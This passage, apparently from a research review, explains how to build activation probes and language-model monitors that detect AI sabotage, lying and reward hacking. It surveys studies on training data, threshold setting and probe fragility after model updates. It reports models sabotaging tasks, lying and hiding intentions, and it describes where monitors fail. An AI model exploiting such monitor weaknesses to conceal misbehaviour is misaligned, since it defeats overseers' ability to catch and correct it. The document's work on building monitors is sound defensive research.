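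Claude's written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made detection too easy. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". It ran the harmless transcripts through the same procedure, so that signs of editing would not reveal the label. A check of 100 transcripts found no incorrect edits.

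This solution is reasonable for a monitor that reads text, but less so for a probe. The edited sentence describes a wish that Claude may never have had, and rerunning the model on the edited text does not reproduce the activations it had while following the instruction. METR also warns that the prompted cases are often obvious, so a monitor may do better on them than on a model that has learned to hide its intentions.

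### Supplied replies with a label that depends on the context

Forced text can avoid the flaws of the pasted insults in the backdoor experiment. About three-quarters of the *Telling FIBS* training data consists of existing conversations with a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a short reply added at the end. The table shows the label for each reply.

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
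|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

Each reply can be honest or a lie depending on the earlier conversation, so a probe has to use how the reply relates to that conversation and cannot succeed by recognizing the word or its author. The contradiction is also present in the context before the reply begins, whereas nothing in the ordinary trivia questions led up to the pasted insult.

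Another 18% of the data consists of replies that various models wrote themselves, in deception games or under instructions or pressure. Some of these examples mix forced and free text. The researchers first generated a long transcript of an assistant behaving disreputably and then let a model write the last reply, in which it frequently lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy examples to these groups so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. They also balanced the numbers of lies and honest replies and controlled for length.

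With Claude Fable 5 as the judge, an estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The rate can be this low because it is usually clear from the conversation itself whether the reply is false.

### Adding real examples to synthetic ones

Developers can use both synthetic and real data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o generated the training conversations.

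When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words to show that the stakes were high or low. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-based classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

On six outside datasets, five of them real rather than synthetic, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The filter also missed some telltale words. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

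McKenzie and colleagues measured how much real data helped on the four datasets that had separate development examples. As few as 32 real examples clearly improved the probes. Training on synthetic data and then fine-tuning on real examples worked better than training on the real examples alone, even with 256 of them, though the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew. Training on both kinds of data together worked slightly less well than fine-tuning, perhaps because the synthetic examples outnumbered the real ones.

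GPT-4o's conversations still helped, possibly because they contained the property the probe was supposed to detect, which many of the pasted examples in the backdoor experiment lacked.

The study is limited as evidence about lies for two reasons. The probes mostly classified the situation a user described, not the model's own conduct, so the motives and beliefs behind a reply did not matter. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than whether the stakes were high, although people who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them.

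### How many examples a probe needs

The amount of synthetic data needed depends heavily on the property being detected. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three properties: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the main probes used Gemma 3 27B's activations. The test data had 6,462 conversations of 14 different kinds.

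Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC A that a probe reached with n training examples:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, k sets its steepness, and m is the number of examples that gives half the total gain. The table compares the three targets. The loss is how much AUROC fell when the training set shrank from 590 to 80 examples, using prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the test.

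| Target | AUROC lost, by generator | Median m | Transfer between kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.007–0.024 | 22 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 0.013–0.055 | 22 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 0.076–0.208 | 164 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of generated conversation and tested on the others. These scores suggest why the targets differ. For every target, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples of one kind to make half its gain on that kind. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation could recognize nearly all the others, while a probe trained to detect unjustified refusals still needed separate examples of replies that ignored a new document.

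Checkervarty proposes a rough rule for planning. If a target has K kinds of conversation and the transfer AUROC between them is T, a mixed dataset needs about R times as many examples as a dataset of one kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 if transfer is perfect and K if it is no better than chance. For following instructions, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the rule gives 3, but the measured value was about 5. The rule is better for ranking targets than for setting an exact budget, but a developer can apply it to generated data before collecting any real conversations.

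More synthetic data cannot always make up for poor synthetic data. Probes trained on real examples of one kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind, but probes trained on generated examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. With a general prompt, extra examples from Llama lowered the average AUROC for following instructions from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. Prompts that a language model wrote after seeing real examples raised the final AUROC by as much as 0.23. Describing the deployment more accurately can therefore help more than generating more text.

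These small datasets may not be enough for lie detectors. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues' finding that the method of generating data matters most when a behaviour depends on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. In *Telling FIBS*, detection of sabotage by the largest models kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, with the same 28 groups of data. That study used larger probes as well as linear ones, and its test was much further from the training data.

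Combining sources usually helps, but it can make performance worse. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect reward hacking on five of six sources and tested it on the one held out. They did this for each source in turn, and the average AUROC rose from 0.859 before training to 0.895 after. Performance improved on five of the held-out sources but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other, a dataset of short tasks with easily exploited scoring rules.

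When the training and test examples came from the same six sources, the AUROC was 0.997. The test sets were not identical, but a random split clearly overstated how well the detector would handle a new source. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise concludes that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers that detect requests to misuse a model for cyberattacks.

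### When a model learns better from mistakes it never makes

The confession experiment by Chaurasia, Tan and Li shows that a model's own text is not always the better choice for training. They asked GPT-4.1 each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They trained one version to confess to wrong answers it had given, and another to confess to wrong answers it had never chosen. Both versions learned from the same questions and the same number of examples.

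In one test, the model's response was prefilled with a right or wrong answer, and a system prompt told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. The model was then asked whether the answer was truthful. The score was the percentage of wrong answers it confessed to minus the percentage of right answers it falsely confessed to. Training on supplied errors gave a score of 48, while training on the model's own errors gave 5, about the same as no training. The prefilled answers may have favoured the model trained on supplied errors, but that model also did better in a test where GPT-4.1 acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address.

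Its drawback was the loss of accuracy described earlier, with an error rate of 48% against 11% for training on the model's own mistakes. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0% in the summary and 9% in the results. If 9% is the right comparison, training on the model's own mistakes barely reduced accuracy.

It is not known why supplied errors worked better, though Chaurasia and colleagues tested two possible explanations. GPT-4.1 may have believed its own mistakes, so that training it to disown them did not teach honesty. But models trained on mistakes it made about 13% of the time and models trained on mistakes it made about 65% of the time did almost equally well. Training on its own errors might also have taught the model to reject only its own answers, but both versions rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives.

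These results come mostly from single runs of one model, and they may not apply to detectors. The method also trains the model to give the wrong answers, which Chaurasia and colleagues blame for the lost accuracy. Fitting a probe does not change the model, so it avoids this risk, but supplied errors may not have the same advantage for probes.

### What happens when the model is updated

Like a reward model's labels, a detector's training data can become outdated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and left the probes unchanged while updating the models. The test prompts stayed the same, so any drop in the probes' performance came from the changes to the models.

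Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantized. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a drop this large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

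Newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had generally moved to other directions instead of disappearing. Duan also found that aligning the updated model's activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, fixed all 111 cases in the repair test that needed fixing. This realignment corrects for a change in how the model represents text, much like the conversion between models that Shi and colleagues used. However, it cannot supply examples of new ways the updated model might lie.

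### A procedure for building a detector

A team could combine these methods as follows:

1. Have the same author write both the good and the bad examples. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes 550 harmless runs by Claude Opus 4.5, which also produced the benchmark's attacks. The harmless runs use the same 116 tasks in matching proportions, so neither the author nor the task reveals the label.

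2. Match the wording and length of the two classes. Otherwise a detector can do well just by flagging a phrase, as with the denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench. Where possible, use replies that are honest in one context and false in another, as in *Telling FIBS*.

3. Remove instructions to misbehave, and any mention of them, from what the detector reads, since probes can depend heavily on such clues. Apply the same edits to both classes, as METR did. For a probe, compare results with and without the instruction, because removing it also changes the activations.

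4. Check what the model believes. Ask the question neutrally several times, as in the ten-answer check, and look for signs that the model is playing a part. Discard cases where the pressure may have changed its mind.

5. Reserve the model's own misbehaviour for testing, and keep at least one whole source out of training, since Quan and colleagues found near-perfect results on familiar sources and much weaker ones on new sources. If a detector catches 90% of 50 test cases, the margin of error is still about 8 percentage points. Once there are enough cases for testing, use the rest for fine-tuning, because as few as 32 real examples helped the high-stakes probes.

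6. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic from the deployed model, after reviewing a sample for missed misbehaviour. A default threshold can fail badly. With a cutoff of 50 out of 100, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the harmless examples in *RH-Detect*, although its AUROC was 0.82. Check the false-alarm rate again on new traffic. The *Telling FIBS* thresholds came from the same harmless actions used in the test, so the rate in deployment could be different.

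7. Retest the detector after every model update, starting with fine-tuned models and the most fragile probes. Compare old and new activations on the same text, and try Duan's label-free realignment if they have shifted. Then test on fresh replies from the updated model, and collect new training examples if it now misbehaves in different ways.
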